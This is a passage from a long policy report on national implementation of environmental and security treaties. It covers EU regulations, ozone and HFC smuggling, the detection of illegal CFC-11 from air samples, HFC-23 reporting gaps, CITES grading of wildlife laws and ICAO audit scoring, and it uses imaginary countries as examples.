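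Countries outside the protocol can also challenge importing countries at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel largely sided with the United States, Canada and Argentina over the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because not every WTO member had joined it. A country that writes a precautionary law under the protocol may therefore still have to defend that law under trade rules.

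Gene editing, a newer technique, can change a plant without leaving foreign DNA in it, and governments disagree about whether the result is a living modified organism. Kenya exempts some of these crops from its biosafety rules, while South Africa decided in 2021 to regulate them like other modified organisms. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, parties were invited to submit their rules on such techniques for the meeting in Yerevan.

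### What the unevenness has cost

Exporters' losses are easiest to document where a biosafety law works. In November 2013 Chinese officials began rejecting shipments of American maize because they contained a variety from the seed company Syngenta that China did not approve until about a year later. American farmers accused Syngenta of selling the seed too early and eventually won a settlement of about $1.5 billion. Both countries had working approval systems, and the losses arose because the United States approved the maize years before China did. China could have required its own approval without any treaty.

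The EU's delays are also hard to blame on the protocol, since the EU had in effect stopped approving new modified crops by 1999, before governments adopted the treaty. A sound estimate of the cost to exporters would have to compare trade under the protocol with trade under the laws that countries would have passed anyway.

Importing countries can lose access to seed or food, but the evidence is mostly individual cases. During southern Africa's food shortage in 2002, Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted donated maize that might be genetically modified if it was milled first, so that nobody could plant it. Zambia, which had no biosafety law yet, refused it. A law would have given Zambia a procedure for deciding, though it might still have refused. The commercial cost is probably small for many of the countries without a law today, because a seed company might ignore a Caribbean island of 70,000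 people whatever its law said.

The hardest question is whether the gaps have made anyone less safe. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no conclusive evidence that modified crops had caused environmental problems, but added that long-term changes are difficult to assess. The committee looked mainly at crops that some authority had approved, so its findings are less informative about seed that nobody has assessed for local conditions.

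Figures on illegal shipments don't settle the matter either. An earlier compliance committee report under the Convention on Biological Diversity mentions 28 parties that had become aware of an illegal cross-border movement of a modified organism. Of these, 23 had not published the information in the database. Countries with good laboratories are also more likely to discover such shipments. The protocol defines a movement as illegal only if it breaks a country's own implementing measures, so Arden, which has none, could truthfully report no illegal shipments.

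## EU regulations as one implementing law for many states

The European Union can pass a regulation, a kind of law that binds companies in all 27 member states at once. If Arden, the imaginary country without a solvent law, joined the EU, its factory might have to stop making the solvent that day, even though Arden's parliament had never voted on solvents.

### Regulations, directives and treaties

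Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Under the same article, a directive binds member states to a result but leaves them the choice of "form and methods", so each has to pass its own law.

The difference matters most when a government misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law. People can often still rely on the directive against the state, but since 1986 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party. A directive on the solvent would therefore not bind Arden's factory until Arden legislated, while a regulation would bind it directly.

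A self-executing treaty is still an agreement between states, whereas EU lawmakers write regulations for companies and officials. Article 216 makes treaties that the EU concludes binding on its institutions and member states, but it doesn't mention companies. The EU usually has to pass a law to bind companies, much as a country would.

Even dualist member states do not need a new statute for each regulation. Ireland, for example, passed one act when it joined, and that act also gives force to later regulations.

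Lawyers distinguish direct applicability from direct effect. A regulation is directly applicable because it is law in every member state without a national act. One of its provisions has direct effect if it is precise enough for a court to enforce for or against somebody. The ban on importing CFCs in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/590* (2024), on ozone-depleting substances, has direct effect, so a customs officer can stop a cargo under it. The regulation also requires member states to "lay down the rules on penalties". This requirement is also law in every member state, but a judge cannot fine an importer under it because it doesn't set the fine.

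Even when an EU regulation prohibits something, courts still need a statute to punish it. In one case, counterfeit watches and clothes were passing through Austria. An EU regulation on counterfeits covered transit, but the Austrian court thought that Austrian criminal law covered only imports and exports. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that if this was so, Austria could not punish anyone for the transit, although the regulation prohibited it.

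### Why the EU acts as a single party

The EU is a party to the Montreal Protocol alongside its member states, and it has to license trade and limit consumption for the whole Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) that the member states could hardly meet these duties if each ran its own system. The Commission runs the central system and so has an interest in keeping it, but its argument is sound. Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, so an importer refused a licence in one country could bring its gas in through another.

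The proposal also rejected turning the existing ozone regulation into a directive. That would have burdened the member states with 27 sets of legislation and left companies unsure of the rules in the meantime.

Production is still regulated partly at the national level. Each member state has its own production limit under the protocol and is responsible for reporting what its factories make and destroy. The Commission reports the Union's imports and exports and prepares draft production figures for governments to check.

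### Who licenses, inspects and punishes

EU regulations that implement treaties divide the work between the Commission and national authorities in different ways:

| Regulation | Licence or quota | Inspection | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/590, ozone-depleting substances | Commission | National authorities | Member states; the Commission can also revoke a licence |
| 2024/573, fluorinated gases | Commission | National authorities | Member states; the Commission also cuts a company's quota |
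| 2021/821, dual-use exports | National authorities | National authorities | Member states |
| 1946/2003, exports of modified organisms | Consent from the importing country | National authorities | Member states |

The ozone regulation bans nearly all production, trade and use of the listed substances, with exceptions such as raw material for other chemicals and fire protection in some aircraft. If Crane, the imaginary refrigerant importer, were an EU company with an exempt cargo, it would apply for a licence through the European Commission's electronic system, and the Commission would have 30 days to process the application. The licence would cover a period of time. EU lawmakers considered a separate licence for each shipment disproportionate, because a link between the licensing and customs systems lets officers check every cargo automatically.

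The Commission can ask Crane for information, but under the regulation only national inspectors visit its warehouse. They normally arrive unannounced, and they also have to check online marketplaces. Each member state sets its own fines, within limits. For illegal trade, the maximum fine must be at least five times the market value of the goods, or eight times if the company offends again within five years.

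The European Union's regulation on fluorinated gases, also from 2024, adds quotas. These gases include HFCs, which the Kigali Amendment limits. Each year the Commission allocates quotas to individual producers and importers, who pay €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about €4,300 per tonne of HFC-134a, long the standard gas in car air conditioners. To stop traders from collecting extra quota through shell companies, the regulation treats companies with the same owner as one and allows only one company to register at each address.

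A company that exceeds its quota loses twice the excess from later allocations. Suppose Crane exceeds this year's quota by 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and is due 100,000 next year. It loses 140,000, so it gets nothing next year and 40,000 less the year after. The Commission can impose this cut without waiting for a national prosecutor, though it usually depends on company reports or national officials to learn of the excess. Large importers must have an independent auditor confirm their reports.

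The dual-use regulation leaves much more to governments, which regard arms and security as national matters. It gives all EU exporters the same control list, which the Commission updates every year, according to *Dual Use*, a page from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET). But Global Sanctions' *Export controls* notes that national legislation contains the provisions on authorisation and enforcement. If Falk, the imaginary maker of milling machines, were in the EU, it would apply to its own government for a licence valid for exports from anywhere in the Union. A lenient licensing office could therefore undermine a strict one. To reduce this risk, an office that wants to approve a sale must first consult any other member state that has recently refused essentially the same sale.

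The rules for exporters also differ between member states. Under an optional clause, a member state can require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter merely has grounds for suspecting a link to weapons. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Italy, Austria and Sweden had adopted this rule by May 2026, but Germany, France and the Netherlands had not. The Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia have also adopted it. Falk might therefore need to apply for a licence in Vienna because of a suspicion that would not require it to apply in Munich.

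Member states can also control additional goods on grounds of public security or human rights. In 2023 the Netherlands did this for advanced chipmaking machines that were not on the EU list. The law firm Sidley (2021) explains that another member state may restrict an export because the item is on such a national list, but it has to inform the exporter in advance. The other governments don't have to follow, so one country's extra controls can spread to some member states and not others.

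The regulation on modified organisms implements the Cartagena Protocol's rules on exports. If Jessop, the imaginary seed company, were based in the EU, it would have to notify Delmark's authority before the first shipment and wait for written consent. It would also have to send copies of the documents to its home authority and the Commission. Neither would issue a licence, because the importing country decides whether to accept the seed.

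Other EU laws govern imports and planting, and the EU can design them to allow different results in different member states. In 2015 it changed one to let member states ban the cultivation of crops that the EU had approved, and more than half did so.

National officials also need instructions before they can apply a regulation. Both 2024 regulations on gases took effect on 11 March. Greece's revenue authority, AADE, which runs the customs service, issued instructions on fluorinated gases in mid-May and on ozone-depleting substances in late July, according to its *Fluorinated Greenhouse Gases (F-GASES)* and *Ozone Depleting Substances (ODS)*. Member states had until the end of 2025 to notify the Commission of their penalties.

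### Euratom's inspectors

The EU's strongest system covers civil nuclear material. It rests on the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created a separate European community for atomic energy that shares the EU's institutions. Operators of nuclear plants declare their material directly to the Commission and keep the records it specifies, and the Commission verifies that nobody diverts the material from its declared use (IEU Monitoring (2025)). The Commission therefore doesn't have to rely on national authorities to pass on operators' figures.

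Commission inspectors can enter any place, see any data and question anyone who handles the material as part of their job. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If that would be too slow, the Commission can issue a written order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The member state must then make sure the inspectors get in.

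The Commission can also punish the operator by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, taking away nuclear material, or placing the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it placed a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, under administration after the factory sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake, and the company sued unsuccessfully.

No other regulation described here gives the Commission so much control over a company. National regulators still license nuclear plants and supervise their safety, and the system doesn't cover material for military use. The system has unusual advantages because relatively few sites handle significant amounts of nuclear material, operators can weigh and measure it, and the community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium under the Euratom Treaty. Governments agreed to this when Europe's nuclear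 industry was small and neighbouring countries wanted to watch West Germany closely.

The rules for direct supervision also need updating. A 2022 evaluation found that the 2005 safeguards regulation had worked but had gradually become less effective, mainly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed (European Commission). The Commission runs the safeguards system, so its criticism is more persuasive than its praise. A new regulation took effect in July 2025 (European Commission (2025)), but operators will use many of the old reporting forms until October 2028, according to the Lithuanian nuclear regulator VATESI.

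### Illegal refrigerants under a common law

HFC quotas worked differently across the EU despite the common text. They began in 2015 under an earlier regulation, and prices rose sharply as a large cut approached in 2018. Smugglers responded with the same methods they had used for CFCs in the 1990s.

Nobody knows how much gas smugglers brought in. In 2022 the European fluorinated gas industry estimated that illegal trade could make up as much as 30 per cent of the market and cost companies up to €640 million a year in lost profits, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Both figures are upper limits, and they come from an industry whose members sell the legal gas, lose business to smugglers and benefit if governments take the problem seriously.

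A 2019 survey of car repair shops by the German state of Hesse put the illegal share of HFC-134a at about 25 per cent. Hesse did not sell the gas, so it had no commercial interest in the result. But German states enforce the chemicals laws, so a high figure could help Hesse's officials obtain more powers, and it could also embarrass them. The survey covered one gas in one trade and one region, and any exact share is uncertain because the workshops had trouble tracing their gas.

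The two estimates are similar, but they cover different years and markets, so they don't confirm each other. Both reached the public debate partly through the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns for tighter controls. The agency itself calculates that smugglers can make more than €20,000 per tonne, and that governments across Europe may have lost about €77 million a year in value-added tax and customs duties between 2018 and 2020. None of these figures establishes the size of the illegal market, but together with the agency's finding that suspect gas was widely available online, they make it hard to dismiss the trade as marginal.

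Germany had the same regulation as every other member state and a comparatively well-funded administration, but the quota applied only when a company first put HFCs on the market. A workshop that bought a cylinder later had no duty under the regulation to check whether a quota covered it. In 2021 Germany amended its chemicals law to require everyone in the supply chain to provide documents linking their HFCs to a quota. A workshop in Cologne could then be in breach if it had no papers for a cylinder, even though a workshop in a member state without such a law could legally use an identical one.

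The Environmental Investigation Agency calls the German law a good first step but would prefer a digital system that follows the gas from importer to user, possibly worldwide. A national tracing law does little about cylinders that leave the country. The 2024 regulation empowers the Commission to introduce tracing across the EU, which would make Germany's extra requirement a common rule.

The regulation also addresses differences in fines between countries by setting minimum levels for the maximum fine, but a court can still impose much less. These levels matter only if inspectors find the gas. Suppose a smuggler gains the full value of a cargo when he succeeds and pays a fine of five times that value when he fails. He would still make a profit on average if officials caught fewer than one cargo in six.

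Some authorities also use tax law. In March 2025, Romanian officials took action against two companies over about €2 million in damages from sales of these gases without the proper taxes. Romania could do this without any change to the EU regulation, just as American prosecutors had used an excise tax against CFC smugglers.

The record on ozone-depleting substances is better. A 2019 Commission evaluation found that the earlier ozone regulation had ensured compliance with the Montreal Protocol and treated companies in different member states equally. Here too the Commission was assessing its own system, but production and sales had ended for almost all uses. A near-total ban is also easier to police than a quota, because a cylinder of CFC-12 in a repair shop is suspicious in itself, while legal and illegal HFC-134a look the same.

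### Gaps that remain, and why few regions could copy the EU

A regulation closes the adoption gap for the duties it places on companies, and does so in every member state on the same day. It also prevents content gaps like the one Brome created by defining "producer" too narrowly, because national parliaments don't rewrite the definition. If the EU made the same mistake, it would apply in all 27 member states, but one amendment could correct it.

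Smaller adoption and content gaps can remain in the laws that a regulation requires member states to pass, as with the Austrian penalties for counterfeits, or in any country that has not given its inspectors the right to enter a warehouse. A regulation does almost nothing to close enforcement gaps. Corvia, with its complete law and two part-time officials, could join the EU and still never visit its solvent factory. The common market could make Corvia's failure more harmful to its neighbours, because gas that enters through a poorly guarded port can travel on without another customs check.

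Few other groups of countries could adopt this method soon, because it depends on powers that EU governments gave up long ago. Many regulations, including the two on gases, need only a qualified majority of governments, so a law can bind companies in a member state that voted against it. EU law overrides conflicting national law, and the Court of Justice can fine governments that ignore its rulings. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union have no comparable power to legislate for companies.

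The West African Economic and Monetary Union comes closer to the EU model. Its eight members agreed that its regulations would apply directly, and in 2007 it adopted one on ozone-depleting substances. Each member still has its own Montreal Protocol cap and ozone office, so the regulation did not create a common licensing authority like the European Commission.

A shared regulation also stops applying to a state that leaves the EU. When Britain left, it copied the regulation on fluorinated gases into its own law and had to set up a separate quota system. In 2024 the EU replaced its version with stricter rules, which did not apply to companies in England, Scotland or Wales.

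## How far states' own reports can be trusted

Parties to a treaty can rarely inspect one another's factories, so they depend on one another's reports. The 1540 Committee's matrices, the OPCW's count of complete laws, and every judgement about whether a country has kept to its Montreal Protocol caps draw heavily on these reports.

### Four reporting faults

Take Ashby, the imaginary CFC producer whose false export claim hid 60 tonnes, so that its country consumed 560 ODP tonnes instead of the permitted 500. The country's report could go wrong in four ways:

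- Nobody sends a report, because the only ozone officer has resigned.
- The report is late and arrives after the parties' yearly meeting.
- The report is honest but uses false company data. The officer adds up what the companies wrote, gets 500 and sends it.
- The state's report is false. The ministry knows about the 60 tonnes and reports 500 anyway.

The Ozone Secretariat can easily tell when a report is missing or late, but it can't tell an honest report of 500 from a dishonest one. Only evidence of what officials knew, such as an inspector's memo, could distinguish them. An official who suspects Ashby but decides not to inspect it falls somewhere between honesty and dishonesty.

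The remedies differ too. A second ozone officer might prevent missing and late reports, and a link to customs records might expose Ashby's false exports, but neither would help if the ministry itself were lying.

### Late and missing ozone data

Each party to the Montreal Protocol must report its production, imports and exports by 30 September of the following year. In 2023, 17.7 per cent of parties missed the deadline, the worst result in ten years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, which drew on an analysis by the secretariat. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that 170 of the 198 parties sent their 2024 figures on time, so the share that missed the deadline in 2025 was lower, at 14 per cent.

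By the end of October 2025 only Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe had not reported. The parties declared all four in non-compliance until their figures arrived. None is a large market for refrigerants, but without the figures nobody could tell whether each had kept to its cap.

A more serious problem is that many governments do not report which countries their imports come from. This reporting is voluntary, but the parties have repeatedly asked for it. Since 2019, between 79 and 87 parties a year have left it out, and they accounted for 17.9 to 37.5 per cent of imports by weight. The secretariat cannot match those imports with the exporting countries' figures.

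Governments neglect some compulsory reports almost completely. Article 9 requires each country to submit a summary of its work on research and public awareness every two years. In ten years the secretariat received five summaries from three parties, the last from Lithuania in 2020.

Figures can also change long after a government has reported them. In 2025 eleven countries, including Brazil and Tuvalu, were seeking to revise their baselines, the reference figures used to calculate their cuts under the treaty. A higher baseline lets a country consume more, so the parties require evidence for each change. The mistake may be an honest one, but a government has more reason to look for mistakes that made its baseline too low than too high.

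No outside experts verify the yearly ozone figures, apart from the Multilateral Fund's checks in some recipient countries. The Kyoto and Paris climate agreements, by contrast, provide for independent technical review. Researchers can't easily check the ozone data themselves, because the secretariat publishes a single weighted total for each country's HFCs.

The totals also leave out CFCs made legally as raw material for other chemicals. The EIA calculates that companies made 222,190 tonnes of supposedly phased-out CFCs in 2023, 99.7 per cent of it for this use. A country can therefore truthfully report almost no CFC production under the treaty's formula while its factories make thousands of tonnes. If a company secretly sold some of this raw material to a foam maker, the national total would become false even though nobody had built a new factory.

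### Comparing the two ends of a shipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an exporting state's figures to be compared with the importing state's, which missing import data often prevent under the Montreal Protocol. Suppose Hollis, the imaginary maker of thiodiglycol, exports 12 tonnes to Delmark. Hollis's government declares 12 tonnes to the OPCW, but Delmark declares nine.

The importer may have hidden the three tonnes, or they may have left in December and arrived in January, in which case Delmark will declare them a year later. They may also have been part of a mixture too weak to count under Delmark's law, or have passed through a free port and entered Delmark's records as coming from another country. The mismatch alone doesn't show which declaration, if either, is wrong, so OPCW staff have to ask both governments.

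In 2008 the convention's members agreed on common definitions of imports and exports for these declarations. The definitions exclude goods passing through a country. They can prevent innocent mismatches between declarations only where national law requires companies to use them. Elsewhere, a real diversion can be hard to distinguish from the many harmless mismatches. Comparing declarations also fails if neither government declares the shipment, or if the exporter and the importer agree on the same false figure.

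Customs data can help a national authority find the company responsible. UNEP's *Information on illegal trade (production and consumption) reported by parties* describes how British officials compared companies' yearly reports on refrigerants with customs records and followed up referrals from a customs office. In 2022 they issued eight penalties to importers without enough quota. But customs records also contain mistakes, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that officials at the 2025 Nairobi meeting stressed the need to verify them.

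### How air samples can reveal a false total

If a substance escapes into the air and stays there for years, scientists can estimate how much the world emits without asking any government. They measure how much the air contains and work out how much natural processes have destroyed:

*Emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed*

Suppose the poisonous solvent from Arden, Brome and Corvia evaporates soon after production and spreads around the world. The air holds 10,000 tonnes at the start of the year, and sunlight destroys 10 per cent of it, or 1,000 tonnes. At the end of the year the air holds 10,020 tonnes. Emissions must have replaced the 1,000 tonnes destroyed and added another 20, for a total of 1,020 tonnes. Governments reported making only 900 tonnes, so their reports leave 120 tonnes unaccounted for.

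Three hidden factories making 40 tonnes each would explain the gap exactly, as would a single factory making 120 tonnes in another country. The calculation also can't show whether a government lied, believed a company's false figures or sent no report.

The estimate depends on the rate of destruction. If sunlight destroyed only 9 per cent, emissions would be 920 tonnes and the gap would shrink to 20 tonnes. But an error in this rate affects every year's estimate in much the same way, so a sudden rise in emissions is better evidence than a high level. Natural processes remove about 2 per cent of CFC-11 a year, the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka told the Associated Press (2018).

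Scientists can narrow down the source with a downwind measuring station. If it records more solvent whenever the wind blows from Corvia, part of the missing amount probably comes from there. But Corvia may have hundreds of workshops, and somebody still has to visit them to find the source.

### The unexpected CFC-11

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. Old insulating foam still leaked the gas, and buildings and equipment held about 1.4 million tonnes of it in 2008. Scientists expected these leaks to shrink and the amount in the air to fall faster.

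In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than before. It dropped by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. In the team's simplest calculation, yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, from 54,000 ± 3,000 to 67,000 ± 3,000. The ranges here and below are mostly one standard deviation, so the true value should fall within them about two times in three.

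The team inferred new production by ruling out other explanations. The first was a change in how the atmosphere moves or destroys the gas. In more detailed simulations, such a change could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent. The simulations reproduced such growth only when northern emissions rose.

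Old foam was another possible source of the CFC-11, but it would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier, which the team thought improbable. If demolition were the cause, emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, where builders used most of the foam in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but the team expected those amounts to be small, which left unreported production as the remaining explanation.

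Air reaching a Hawaiian observatory after 2012 contained extra CFC-11, along with other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. The paper reporting this did not name a country, and it was published about five years after the rise began in around 2013. In 2016, members of the research team were still asking at conferences whether the cause was new emissions or unusual atmospheric conditions.

In June 2018 UN Environment (2018), as UNEP then called itself, noted that investigations by the EIA and the *New York Times* pointed to eight factories in China. The following month, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces that they used CFC-11 in foam. EIA said these were more than 85 per cent of the companies surveyed. Laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples that companies had supplied.

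The EIA also claimed that the use these companies described could explain most of the new emissions. That claim is weaker than the evidence of use, because it applies what executives said about their own companies and competitors to the whole industry. According to Dialogue Earth, Chinese officials told the EIA they were following up the findings but could not confirm its calculations.

Rigby and colleagues, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), traced part of the gas with stations in South Korea and Japan. They used wind models to work backwards from polluted air to its origin. As the science magazine Eos reports, they found about 7,000 extra tonnes a year coming from eastern China, mainly from in or around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Later estimates from the American agency NOAA (2021), where Montzka works, show the rise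 and the fall that followed:

| CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounts for roughly half of the increase. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but UNEP acknowledges that the stations covered too little of the world to show where.

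### China's response and the fall in emissions

China's first checks covered 19 foam manufacturers and one business cluster. Officials detected CFC-11 at one company, found none at 12 and continued to investigate six. They also discovered two illegal producers, in Henan and Liaoning, and the police began looking for suspects, according to an embassy letter quoted by EIA.

The environment ministry then inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the raw materials of ten, less than 1 per cent, according to the trade news site Cooling Post. That is hard to reconcile with the EIA's 85 per cent. The ministry's list may have included many companies that had never used such gases, while the EIA may have looked where it expected to find them. The publicity had also given companies several weeks to clean up by August.

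Officials seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 from the two producers. China Daily adds that 14 earlier cases, between 2010 and mid-2018, had led to the destruction of 84 tonnes. In 2019 inspectors arrived unannounced at the Minghe company and found that it had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes, according to Cooling Post.

Most of the CFC-11 used in foam stays there for years, so emissions understate production. NOAA estimates that about 75,000 tonnes, with a range of 46,000 to 112,000, were added to foam and other products in eastern China. Even Minghe used only about 1 per cent of that. Cooling Post's *China urged to strengthen crackdown on CFC11 emissions* reports that the authorities had found only three small production sites, so it remains unknown who made most of the gas.

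Worldwide CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell sharply, and were 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018. Eastern China's emissions were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average, accounting for 60 ± 30 per cent of the worldwide drop from the years of high emissions. China planned its own monitoring stations, and UNEP mentions new laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products.

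Some producers of CFC-11 may have cut back in 2017, before the scientists' paper appeared and the crackdown began. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China also rose after 2013, and they began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11. The publicity and inspections probably helped to end the production or prevent its return, but the measurements don't show how much of the decline they caused, since it may already have begun.

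The measurements also do not prove that production stopped completely. By NOAA's estimates, 2019 emissions were still 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would have expected without the illegal production. CFC-11 leaking from the new foam would explain some of that excess.

Illegal factories don't report their production to the ministry, so the company data behind a national report can be incomplete. The public evidence fits an honest report based on such data better than it fits a deliberate lie. Chinese officials had prosecuted CFC-11 cases since 2010, so they knew production wasn't zero, but no public evidence shows that they knew of production on this scale.

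According to UNEP, the parties responded by asking any country that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances promptly, and by reminding governments to correct their past reports. This still relies on the country to report itself, and the Implementation Committee considers excess production only if the government has reported it. Finding an illegal factory, like seizing smuggled gas, can therefore make a government look worse.

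### HFC-23 and the reported destruction

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that companies now use mainly as a raw material for other chemicals. A tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires producers to destroy it "to the extent practicable", as Cooling Post notes.

Around 2015, China and India, which made about three quarters of the world's HCFC-22, began programmes to destroy its by-product, HFC-23. Stanley and colleagues, in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020), calculated that these programmes should have cut world emissions of HFC-23 by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Air samples showed that emissions had instead risen, reaching 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018, the highest level on record.

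The paper offers two explanations. Companies may have destroyed less HFC-23 than governments reported, or somebody may have made HCFC-22 without reporting it. Neither country had joined the Kigali Amendment by 2018, so a shortfall would not have breached it.

A state's report can be wrong even when it covers every factory, because an owner may have supplied wrong figures. Suppose a plant makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and, as a by-product, 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23. The owner reports that an incinerator destroyed all the HFC-23, but the incinerator was out of order for 36 days while production continued, so about 100 tonnes escaped. That is equivalent to almost 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The owner may have lied, or may have assumed that the incinerator worked all year.

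This discrepancy has lasted much longer than the one for CFC-11. According to an industry summary of the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023, about the same gap as a year earlier. Using the weight above, that is equivalent to 166 to 187 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

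In November 2025 the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to analyse the difference further, including the methods behind both sets of figures. They invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain by the end of February 2026 how they estimate HFC-23 emissions, if they had not already done so. They also invited the relevant countries to report how much HFC-23 their plants had generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025, and to examine their own emissions. The panels' update was due at the meeting in Kigali in November 2026. The requests to countries were voluntary, and none provided for outside inspection of incinerators.

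### Why scientists could check these reports

CFC-11 was unusually well suited to this kind of check. It has no natural source and lasts about 50 years in the air, so each tonne remains measurable long after its release. Scientists had tracked it since the late 1970s and knew roughly how fast it breaks down. Reported production was close to zero, which gave them a clear prediction to test. If companies had still been legally making hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, an extra 13,000 could have gone unnoticed among the uncertainties.

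The illegal production also had to be large to be detected. The increase was uncertain by 5,000 tonnes, so Minghe's 849.5 tonnes would not have stood out in the world total even if all of the gas had escaped in one year.

The regional tracing depended on where the stations were. South Korea and Japan lie downwind of eastern China, and scientists there could measure and publish without China's permission. Many other industrial regions have no neighbour in a position to do this. In November 2025 the parties set aside $100,000 for further work on possible new sites and asked the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for pilot projects. Countries take part voluntarily, so a government can refuse to host a station, although it can't stop a neighbour from building one.

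Few other treaties cover anything that can be checked in this way. Thiodiglycol mostly stays in a drum or ends up in ink, and a modified maize seed leaves no worldwide trace of the company that sold it. Checking reports on either requires the companies' records, samples of the goods or permission to enter the premises.

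## How international bodies grade and correct national laws

National laws are usually public, so an international body can review them without taking air samples or getting permission to enter a factory. The 1540 Committee's matrix records which laws a state has but doesn't grade them. The bodies that deal with wildlife trade, aviation and money laundering do give grades, and a country with a bad grade can lose trade, flights or foreign investment.

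### Wildlife laws and trade suspensions

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates trade in more than 40,900 species, mostly through permits, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). A report by the treaty's secretariat, CITES's *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025), names four things that national law must allow a government to do:

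- designate a management authority, which issues permits, and a scientific authority, which advises it
- prohibit trade that violates the convention
- penalise such trade
- confiscate specimens that people have illegally traded or possess

According to CITES's *Legislative status table* (2025), the secretariat puts a law in Category 1 if it generally meets all four requirements, Category 2 if it meets one to three, and Category 3 if it meets none. Suppose a country's wildlife law meets every requirement except the one to allow confiscation. A smuggler caught there with 50 parrots would pay a fine but keep the parrots, and the law would be in Category 2.

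In December 2024, 117 of the 185 parties were in Category 1, 47 in Category 2 and 20 in Category 3. Turkmenistan had just joined and had no grade yet. Zambia has since reached Category 1, according to a hunting group's press release in The Outdoor Wire (2026). The Philippines has also reached it. *PH attains top CITES status* (2026), from the Philippine fisheries bureau (BFAR), claims that the status means a country's laws fully meet the requirements for effective implementation and enforcement.

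The CITES secretariat mainly checks the text of a country's law, so a country can be in Category 1 and still have problems with compliance and enforcement. Laos had reached Category 1 by December 2024. Three months later, CITES recommended suspending trade in animals with Laos because of such problems, according to a list from Japan's trade ministry, METI.

CITES can also recommend a suspension of commercial trade with a country whose law is inadequate. The suspension starts after 60 days unless the country adopts an adequate law or takes "significant and substantive steps" towards one. Other countries apply the suspension to companies through their own implementing laws. After the United States suspended trade with Liberia and three other countries in 2006, it treated their export permits for commercial shipments as invalid, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2008). An American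 importer could lose a Liberian supplier because Liberia's parliament had not passed an adequate law.

In November 2023 CITES recommended suspensions for at least six countries with inadequate laws:

| Country | Suspended in January 2024? | Position about a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | No | Complete law |
| Congo | No | Draft revised three times, adoption promised for early 2025 |
| Comoros | No | No word since sending a draft |
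| Oman | Yes | Law adopted, regulations still in draft |
| Dominica | Yes | Sent an update that showed no progress |
| Libya | Yes | No update since May 2022 |

The threat may have helped in Sierra Leone, Congo and Oman. But Botswana and Andorra completed their laws in the same period without facing such a recommendation, so some of this progress might have happened anyway. The secretariat was also flexible about the deadline, accepting a draft from the Comoros that arrived 20 days after the other suspensions had begun.

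### How an aviation audit becomes a percentage

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for its member states, whose authorities license and inspect airlines, pilots and airports. ICAO auditors examine eight elements of this oversight. The first five cover what a state has set up, such as laws and staff, and the last three cover how the authority uses them.

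Auditors go through several hundred questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. Questions about activities that a country doesn't have drop out. The remaining answers produce a score:

*Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100*

Suppose ICAO audits Corvia, the imaginary country with complete laws and hardly any inspectors. The numbers of questions here are invented too:

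| Element | Applicable questions | Satisfactory answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Detailed regulations | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Organisation of the authority | 80 | 56 | 70% |
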